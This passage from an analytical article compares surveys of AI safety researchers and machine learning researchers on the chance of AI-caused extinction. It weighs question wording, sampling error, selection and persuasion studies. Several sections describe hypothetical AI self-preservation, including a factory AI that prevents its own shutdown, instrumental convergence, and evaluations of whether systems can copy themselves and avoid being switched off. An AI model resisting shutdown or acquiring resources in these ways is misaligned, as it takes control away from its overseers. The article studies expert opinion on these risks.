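| Unmatched headline | 5% (16.2%), 2023 | 30% (40%), 2021 | 6 | 2.5 | 8.1 | Outcome, cause, date |
| Any AI cause, at any time | 5% (16.2%), 2023 | 10% (23%), 2020 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Outcome, answer format, date |
| Failure of control or intent | 10% (19.4%), 2023 | 30% (40%), 2021 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.9 | Outcome, exact cause, date |
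| This century | 5% (14.4%), 2023 | 25% (34%), 2026 | 5 | 2.4 | 6.3 | Causes covered, deadline, date |

None of these questions has respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so the pairs at least match in that respect.

The difference between an odds ratio of 2 and one of 8 matters to anyone who uses these estimates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of a race to develop AI. Lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, an odds ratio of 9, cuts the extra risk from racing instead of following a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The 75% and 25% figures both come from forecasting groups. The paper cites the machine learning researchers' medians of 5% to 10% only for comparison.

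### Any AI cause, at any time

The smallest gap is between the any-cause question from 2023 and the main question in the 2020 safety survey. Both cover every way AI could cause the disaster, and neither has a deadline.

However, existential catastrophe is the broader of the two outcomes, which makes the gap look too big. Two other differences make it look too small. Some respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, and the list of percentages respondents chose from had many low options.

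The three years between the surveys matter less for machine learning researchers. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year, and answers to the any-cause question barely changed between 2022 and 2023. Using the 2022 mean changes the ratio of means from 1.4 to 1.5. No similar comparison is available for safety researchers. If they became more worried after ChatGPT came out, using their 2020 answers understates the gap in 2023.

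The gap reverses if the 2020 survey is paired with the control question instead. The safety researchers surveyed in 2020 put about half of the risk on AI systems with the wrong goals. Half of their overall estimate is very roughly 5% using the median and 11% or 12% using the mean. Machine learning researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% for a failure to control advanced AI. The calculation for safety researchers is crude because people with high overall estimates may have put more than half of the risk on wrong goals. Still, the 2020 survey gives little evidence that safety researchers were much more worried than machine learning researchers about losing control of AI.

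### Failure of control or intent

Bensinger's intentions question is the closest match for the control question. Respondents to both questions typed in their own number, so the answer format can't explain the difference.

The safety survey's question covers a broader outcome in this pair too. Any respondents who, like Bensinger, counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as qualifying would have given higher probabilities, which widens the gap.

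The causes overlap but differ. An AI system can fail to do what its deployers intended while people can still switch it off. People can also lose control of a system that is doing what its deployer wanted, for example if someone builds one to seize power. The control question could include this second case, but the intentions question excludes it. It isn't clear which cause is more likely overall.

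Bensinger's reputation and the large share of MIRI staff probably widened the gap too. Excluding MIRI staff and people who gave no employer lowers the median to 26% and the mean to 28%, which reduces the odds ratio to 3.2 and the ratio of means to 1.4, the same as for the any-cause pair.

On the machine learning side of this pair, a few different answers would have widened the gap instead. If about ten of the 661 people who got the control question had answered 5% rather than 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, probably to 5%. With a median of 5%, the odds ratio would have been 8.1, as in the unmatched comparison.

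### This century

The pair with the largest gap has the most similar outcomes, since both questions are about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The summit wording omits "severe", so it might cover a few more futures, which would widen the gap slightly.

A bigger problem, which also exaggerates the gap, is that the summit question covers all causes while the other covers only AI. If 5 percentage points of the typical attendee's 25% were for other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered plagues, 20% is left for AI, and the odds ratio falls from 6.3 to 4.8.

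The difference in deadlines, by contrast, tends to make the gap look smaller. For someone answering in February 2026, the year 2100 was about 74 years away, so the summit attendees gave a higher estimate for a shorter period. The effect is probably small, because half of them expected an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, which leaves plenty of time for a disaster before either deadline.

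The summit survey also came more than two years later. If machine learning researchers had become more worried by 2026, the gap that year would be smaller than the one in the table.

In the 2020 safety survey, the median probability of existential catastrophe within 50 years was 5%, the same as machine learning researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The safety researchers' mean was 12%, compared with 14.4% for the machine learning researchers. Over 100 years, the safety researchers' figures should fall between their 50-year answers and the answers with no deadline, which puts the median between 5% and 10% and the mean between 12% and 23%.

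With the machine learning question held fixed, the odds ratio is between 1 and 2.1 using the 2020 safety survey, but 6.3 using the 2026 safety survey. The choice of safety survey affects the odds ratio more than any other choice in the comparison.

### Medians that move in jumps

Ratios of medians are a coarse measure. So many people answer exactly 5% or 10% that the ratio can double or halve when opinions have hardly changed.

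Machine learning researchers' own median answers to the any-cause and control questions differ by an odds ratio of 2.1, the same as the odds ratio between machine learning researchers and the 2020 safety researchers. A ratio of 2 between medians is therefore weak evidence that two groups disagree.

Means don't jump in this way, but very high estimates pull them up, especially among machine learning researchers. On the any-cause and 100-year questions, the machine learning researchers' mean is about three times their median. In the 2021 and 2026 safety surveys, the mean is less than one and a half times the median. The ratio of means is therefore smaller than the ratio of medians in every pair, and it understates how much typical members of the two groups differ.

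Another way to compare the groups is to find where the median safety researcher would rank among machine learning researchers:

- **2020 safety survey:** 53% of machine learning researchers gave less than 10% on the any-cause question, so a safety researcher who answered 10% would be just above the middle.
- **2021 safety survey:** An answer of 30% to the control question would be near the start of the most worried quarter.
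- **2026 summit survey:** For the 100-year question, the middle half ended between about 20% and 25%. An answer of 25% would be in or at the edge of the most worried quarter.

By this measure, typical respondents to the 2021 and 2026 surveys are much more worried than most machine learning researchers, but their estimates are not unusual.

### How uncertain the safety medians are

The safety surveys had only 44, 59 and 75 respondents, so their medians could have been quite different by chance. If the respondents are a random sample from a large group, each is equally likely to be above or below the group's true median, like a coin toss. In 44 tosses, the number of heads is between 16 and 28 about 95% of the time. For the survey with 44 respondents, the true median should therefore lie between the 16th-lowest and the 29th-lowest answer, with about 95% confidence.

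Bensinger's write-up lists enough individual answers to set limits on the 16th-lowest and 29th-lowest. For the intentions question, the 16th-lowest is at least about 10%, and the 29th-lowest is at most 56%. Filling in the unlisted answers with plausible numbers that fit the published mean and median narrows this range to roughly 20% to 50%. Compared with the machine learning researchers' 10%, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 9.

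For the summit survey, the same method gives an interval from the 22nd-lowest to the 38th-lowest of the 59 answers. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and interpolating between those figures and the median puts the interval at about 20% to 40%. The odds ratio relative to 5% is therefore between 4.8 and 12.7.

Clarke and his co-authors released no individual answers to their question about overall risk, so nobody outside the team can calculate an interval for the 2020 median. Moving that median from 10% to the next option on their list, 15%, would raise the odds ratio from 2.1 to 3.4, and a median of 5% would leave no gap.

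The means are a better test of whether chance alone could have produced the gaps. The means differ by about 20 percentage points for both the control pair and the century pair. Chance could plausibly account for 6 to 9 of those points, so both gaps reflect real differences between the people who answered. For the any-cause pair, the means differ by only 6.8 points. If the 2020 answers were about as spread out as those in the other surveys, the 95% interval for that gap is about 1 to 13 points.

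These calculations may overstate the role of chance, because they treat the respondents as a small sample of a very large group. Clarke and his co-authors heard from more than half of the people they invited, so few other answers could have changed the result. But the calculations ignore non-response bias and the mismatches between the questions, which are probably bigger problems.

### A gap of two to six times the odds

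Across the three pairs, the safety researchers' odds are two to six times those of machine learning researchers, and their mean probability is 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. The difference in beliefs about the same outcome seems more likely to fall in the lower half of the odds range. Most of the known mismatches in the control and century pairs exaggerate the gap, and leaving out MIRI or subtracting a modest amount for other causes lowers their odds ratios to between 3 and 5. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because the any-cause pair, which sets the low end of the range, has the oldest data on safety researchers and an answer format that may have lowered the estimates.

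All three pairs use the same 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, so they aren't independent. If the survey's median is too high or too low, every ratio is off in the same direction. The range of ratios also isn't a confidence interval.

Questions that look equivalent can get very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, and also when machines will be able to outdo people in every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. The gaps between answers to the three extinction questions were smaller, but those questions were much closer in wording than any pair in the table.

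Matching the wording also doesn't control for differences in who answers. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered almost the same question as the any-cause group, but their mean before the event was 50.5%. That is 3.1 times the machine learning researchers' mean, a larger ratio than for any of the safety surveys.

Only very large errors could remove the gap in the century pair. The typical summit attendee's estimate for AI alone would match the machine learning researchers' 5% only if four fifths of the 25% came from other causes, or from kinds of disempowerment too mild to count in the 2023 survey. That is hard to believe of people who work on existential risk and mostly expect artificial general intelligence within a decade. The any-cause gap is much easier to remove, since a handful of safety researchers choosing 5% instead of 10%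 might have closed it.

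## What happens when both groups answer the same question?

Giving several groups the same questionnaire removes the effect of differences in wording, which pairing similar questions can only reduce. Everyone sees the same words and the same answer format at about the same time, so any remaining gap between the groups must come from what people believe, how they read the question, who chose to answer, or chance.

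Four surveys come close to asking both groups the same question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom compared four groups they had surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The Forecasting Research Institute asked several kinds of expert about extinction in its 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues split the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey by how much they had thought about the subject. Field compared safety researchers with academics and people in industry.

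| Survey | Closest to safety researchers | Closest to machine learning researchers | Their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 survey | Attendees of conferences on general AI | 100 most-cited AI authors | Mean of 24% against 8% |
| 2022 tournament | General existential-risk experts | AI experts | Median of 4.75% against 3% |
| 2023 AI Impacts survey | People who had thought a lot about the subject | People who had thought little about it | Median of 9% against 5% |
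| Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | 1.57 against 3.27 out of 5, for agreeing that the risks are overstated |

The people closer to AI safety gave the more worried answer every time, so wording can't fully explain the gap. The size of the gap is much less certain. It was threefold in the oldest survey and less than twofold in the two later ones that asked for probabilities. Only Field's survey identified safety researchers as a group.

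### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI
- people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford in December 2012
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

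Müller and Bostrom's question was almost the same as AI Impacts' later general question, in which respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. Müller and Bostrom labeled the worst outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" instead of "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly than AI Impacts did, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

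| Group | Responses | Response rate | Extremely good (mean) | On balance bad (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 28% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 31% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 8% |

The AGI conference attendees' estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was three times the most-cited authors' estimate and four times the Greek researchers'. Both ratios are larger than the ratios between the means in the paired surveys, which ranged from 1.4 to 2.4.

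Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 24% and 8%. Even if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, the gap would be a little over two standard errors, and real answers are less extreme.

The AGI attendees assigned a combined probability of 52% to the best and worst outcomes, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors. The two groups gave nearly the same probability to outcomes that were only "on balance bad".

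The most worried group, which gave the 24%, consisted largely of people who wanted to build AGI, so the figure shouldn't be read as the view of safety researchers. One of the two Oxford conferences was about the impacts and risks of AGI, but only 7 of the 111 people had come for that one alone. The other was for people who think AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom call the two conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", but they also write that the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work.

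These respondents also expected AI to advance quickly. Their median estimates were a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2040, and a 90% chance that it would lead to machines far better than people at most professions within another 30 years. The most-cited authors' corresponding estimates were 2050 and 50%.

Expecting fast progress can't explain the worry at the philosophy conference, though. That group's answers were 2048 and 60%, much closer to those of the most-cited authors, but it gave an existential catastrophe more than twice the probability they did. Müller and Bostrom describe the group's members as often critical of claims that AI progress will be easy.

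Respondents may have understood the same wording differently. Bostrom had helped to run the Oxford conferences, and many people there would have known that he uses "existential catastrophe" to cover more than extinction. A much-cited author who had never seen the term might well have taken it to mean only extinction, and given a lower number for that reason.

The two conference groups also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. The invitation said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. This could have raised the conference groups' answers, as Bensinger's reputation may have done in 2021. It could also have discouraged sceptics in the other two groups from responding, and those groups had much lower response rates. In that case the real gap would be wider than the table shows.

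Müller and Bostrom write that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, and the mean probability of an existential catastrophe across all respondents was 18%. But 115 of the 170 responses came from two groups of people who had attended a conference on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so the 18% mostly reflects their views rather than those of AI researchers in general. The mean for the other two groups combined was only about 7%.

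The Greek researchers' 6% and the most-cited authors' 8% are close to the 9% mean that AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2023 with its version of the question. Publishing researchers seem to have given similar answers for a decade, regardless of who surveyed them.

Disagreement among AI researchers goes back much further. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American researchers working in or near machine intelligence, which the computer scientist Donald Michie reported in 1973. Among those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. AI safety was not yet a field, so the split can't have been between safety researchers and everyone else.

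### Extinction alone, by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is the only one of the four that asked for the probability of human extinction alone. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and experts on various threats to humanity.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

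Grace and colleagues report the median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval for each group:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

There were 88 superforecasters and 15 general existential-risk experts. The AI, nuclear and biorisk experts came to 59 people between them.

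These groups don't correspond exactly to safety researchers and machine learning researchers. The term "AI expert" applies equally to someone who works on AI safety and someone who trains models. The general existential-risk experts study many kinds of threats to humanity, and they probably resemble safety researchers more in outlook than in daily work.

With those reservations, the gap between the existential-risk experts and the AI experts is small (an odds ratio of 1.6) and very uncertain. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the results are compatible with no gap or a large one.

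The gap between the experts and the superforecasters was much larger. The AI experts put the odds of extinction about 8 times as high as the superforecasters did, and the nuclear and biorisk experts put them 5 times as high. Expertise in AI seems to have mattered less than being a specialist in some threat to humanity. The superforecasters' median was also well below the 2% the institute got from college graduates when it asked them for a percentage.

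The institute's announcement gives medians for all causes combined. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophe, so much of their disagreement must have been about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves about this, as the responses to Ryan Greenblatt's estimate show.

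The narrow question may also explain why the existential-risk experts' estimate of 4.75% is so far below the 25% from the 2026 summit survey (an odds ratio of 6.7). The AI experts' 3% is much closer to machine learning researchers' 5% for extinction or disempowerment (an odds ratio of 1.7).

One possible reason is that people who study existential risk put much of their probability on disempowerment, while machine learning researchers put less there. If so, the gap would be smaller on a question about extinction alone. But the comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the summit question also covered causes other than AI, and different people answered it, after more than three years of rapid progress.

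### People who had thought more about it

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Those who had thought little about them gave a median of 5%, so the odds ratio is 1.9.

All these people had published at the same kinds of venue, received the same invitation, and answered in the same three weeks. In that respect, this is the cleanest of the four comparisons.

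The difference between the medians means less than it seems to, because people prefer round numbers and few answer exactly 9%. A median of 9% means that at most half of the group answered 10% or higher. Among all respondents, about 47% did so across the three versions of the question. The people who had thought a lot were therefore at most a few percentage points more likely than respondents overall to answer 10% or higher, even though their median was nearly twice as high.

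How much respondents had thought about the subject is also a poor proxy for whether they work on safety. The group with the 9% median consists of about 1,100 respondents who said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal. Even if all of the roughly 290 who chose "a great deal" worked on safety, they would make up only about a quarter of that group.

The group probably included far fewer than 290 safety researchers. If it had included 290, and all of them had answered 10% or higher, no more than a third of the others in the group could have done so. People who had thought a lot about AI's impacts but didn't work on safety would then have been clearly less worried than the average respondent. That's possible, since some people study the arguments and reject them, but it's simpler to suppose that safety researchers were a small part of the group.

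Grace and colleagues point out that the link between thought and worry could run in either direction, since thinking about the subject might raise people's estimates, or people might think about it because they are already worried. A single survey can't separate the two, because it doesn't record what respondents believed before they started thinking about the subject.

### Two tables that can't both be right

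A table in the same paper shows a much larger difference, but its figures are almost certainly wrong. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Readers could easily mistake these figures for evidence that machine learning researchers become alarmed once they study the problem.

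The next table in the paper gives median answers to the same general question:

| Outcome | Thought a lot: share above 10% | Thought little: share above 10% | Thought a lot: median | Thought little: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 41% | 68% | 15% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 71% | 34% | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group answered more than 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. The figures for the best outcome conflict too, because a median of 15% means that at least half of the group answered 15% or more, so the share above 10% can't be 41%. People who had thought a lot were less hopeful about the best outcome than the other group according to the percentages, but more hopeful according to the medians.

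The results for the whole sample give reason to distrust the table of percentages. The percentages imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave the worst outcome a probability of more than 10%. In the full sample of 2,704, only 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave it at least 10%. That leaves at most about 30 people among the roughly 970 respondents in neither group. It isn't credible that 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little gave such an answer, but only 3% of those in between did. The medians, however, fit the full sample's 10% and 5% well.

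Both tables are in Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint and are unchanged in the peer-reviewed version of October 2025. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

If the medians are right, people who had thought more about AI risk gave a higher median estimate on the direct question about extinction or disempowerment (9% against 5%), but the median on the general question was 5% for both groups. This also weakens one of AI Impacts' replies to the "1 in X" experiment. In the preprint, AI Impacts cites the table of percentages as its evidence that people who have thought more about AI risk give higher numbers. Without that table, the reply depends on the much smaller difference between 9% and 5%.

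### Agreement instead of probabilities

Field's survey did ask respondents whether they worked on AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10%). His percentages by profession fit a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers (7 of whom seem to have rated the statements) and 7 others.

Seven of his nine statements bear on how worried people are about advanced AI, or on their reasons. A rating of 5 means strong agreement:

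| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
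| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The largest gap is on whether people overstate the risks. Safety researchers mostly disagreed that they do, while academics on average agreed slightly and people in industry agreed a little more. The 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven safety researchers.

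The groups were closer on other statements. Safety researchers, academics and people in industry all tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and to reject the idea that safety work wastes time. People in industry rejected that idea more firmly than the safety researchers did, but the differences between the groups on these two statements, and on self-preservation, are small enough to be due to chance.

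Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, and Field took part in the programme himself. These researchers are a narrower group than the respondents to any of the three safety surveys. Field acknowledges that academics already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

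People can call the risks overstated without thinking them negligible, because their answer depends on what they have heard others say. Across the whole survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and often hears others put it at 50%, might agree with both.

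## Why do the two groups still differ?

Safety researchers gave more worried answers than machine learning researchers even when both groups saw the same question. Selection, exposure and social pressure could each explain this.

Selection could explain the difference if people who already think the risk is high go into AI safety, while people who find it negligible work on something else. Exposure could explain it if safety researchers have studied and been convinced by arguments that most machine learning researchers have never seen. Social pressure could also contribute if people move their answers towards what their colleagues would consider reasonable. This could raise estimates at a safety organisation and lower them in a university department where nobody wants to seem alarmist.

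These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Estimates of people about to enter AI safety | Effect of the arguments on a typical machine learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already high | Small |
| Exposure | Like other researchers' | Large rise |
| Social pressure | Like other researchers' | Small, unless colleagues change their minds too |

If the two groups differ because of exposure, the safety researchers' estimates show roughly what others would estimate after studying the question. But their median mostly reflects who applies for safety jobs if the difference comes from selection.

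### How much selection could explain

Most of the gap could arise because safety organisations recruit people who are already worried, without anyone changing their mind. In 2023, 47% of machine learning researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and the most worried quarter gave it about 20% or more. If safety organisations recruited at random from that 47%, half of the recruits would come from the most worried 23.5% of the field, so their median estimate would be about 20%. That is within the range of medians for the main questions in the safety surveys, which ran from 10% to 30%.

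*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raises the possibility that AI researchers' estimates are also lower because people who expect AI to be a disaster may avoid careers building it.

The Harvard audience in that paper is a good example of selection. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 16 had heard little or nothing about the arguments, while 42 had heard a great deal or called themselves experts. Yet their estimates before the event didn't differ significantly by familiarity. People willing to spend an evening on the subject were already very worried, whether or not they had read much about it. Similar selection could happen when people choose research careers, though that choice is very different from attending a public lecture.

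Most respondents to the 2020 safety survey recalled finding the "Superintelligence" scenario more likely when they were new to the field, which also gives some support to the selection explanation.

### Who knows the arguments

Many AI experts don't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked his respondents how well they knew four ideas, and counted them as unfamiliar if they had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

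| Idea | Meaning | Unfamiliar, all experts | Unfamiliar, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | How to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Many different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
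| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the case for extinction risk because it explains how an AI system with a harmless-sounding goal could become dangerous. A system that runs a factory can't do its job when it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Someone who has never considered this may not see why a machine would resist being switched off.

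Field's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, giving the share as 21%. In his results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

The experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Some of that difference comes from the handful of safety researchers in the sample, who would know the term and reject the statement. Without them, the 15% would rise to roughly 25%. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

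Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data fit equally well with the explanation that people who already worry about AI read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so some of those who didn't know the term for this idea must already have accepted something close to it.

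### Field's reading experiment

An experiment can separate exposure from selection if chance decides who meets the arguments. Field included one in his survey. After rating his nine statements about AI, each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again:

- an excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, which summarises the fears about alignment
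- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that focuses mostly on technologies other than AI
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

After reading, respondents agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but none of the four texts produced a statistically significant change. Even Aschenbrenner's dramatic account had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

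The experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Only 87 people continued after the reading, about 22 per text. If the changes in people's ratings varied as much as the ratings themselves, the difference between two texts' effects would have a standard error of about 0.36 points. Field would easily have detected an effect as large as the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated, but would probably have missed a half-point effect.

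The result shows only that five minutes of reading does not close the gap, and few people would have expected it to. The reading also gave some people new objections. One said that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that anyone who could predict the future that way would be very rich from investing.

### An hour of conversation

Longer exposure seems to have more effect, at least on people who are new to the subject. The Harvard event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers moved the most:

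| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if exposure to the arguments explained the gap, since people who already know them have less to learn. But a 12-point rise from about 50% is an odds ratio of only 1.6, less than the two- to sixfold gap between the safety and machine learning surveys. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares, who is one of the paper's two authors.

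Vael Gates tried something similar with people much closer to the AI Impacts sample. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked them whether two arguments were valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

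More than half of those who responded to each argument accepted it at some point in the conversation (55 of 95 for the first and 55 of 91 for the second). Thirty of those who accepted the first had never heard of AI alignment before. People who rejected the arguments often said that designers wouldn't build a system with such goals, that humans or other AI systems would supervise it, or that testing would catch problems before release.

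In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 82 of 86 people replied to a follow-up five to six months after their interviews. Of those 82, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments.

This is better evidence for exposure than Field's experiment, but it doesn't show how much anyone's estimate changed. A researcher can accept both arguments and still think extinction very unlikely, and a "lasting effect" could be in either direction. The interviewees also knew they were talking to someone who took the risk seriously.

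The opposite theory is that machine learning researchers are calmer because they understand the technology better. Field found that safety researchers knew somewhat less than others about the more difficult machine learning concepts. But in Gates's interviews, the researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates looked at many such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, and AI Impacts found little difference by citations. The findings are therefore weak evidence that technical success makes researchers more worried, and somewhat better evidence that it doesn't make them less worried.

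### Eight weeks of argument

If the two groups differed only in their exposure to the arguments, long discussions between worried and unworried people should bring their estimates together. Experts and superforecasters debated for months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence". Critics objected that participants had dozens of other questions to answer, and that many of the experts didn't know the case for AI risk well enough to make it.

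The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the probability above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

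The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and arranged sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than in the safety surveys and covered only extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

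| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The odds ratio between the medians fell from about 330 to about 210, but the discussions accounted for little of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument for the sceptics' side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

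Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups still differ. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. However, a commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's point that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

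This is strong evidence that the arguments don't convince everyone who studies them. It is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers, because the organisers had picked sceptics whom the tournament had not persuaded. Someone who answers 5% after a moment's thought may be much easier to persuade than a superforecaster who has defended 0.1% for months.

Small changes of mind are also normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The journal Risk Analysis published a version of the AI study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

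### What the disagreement is about

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates, and focused on ones that will have an answer by 2030. None came close to explaining most of the difference. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

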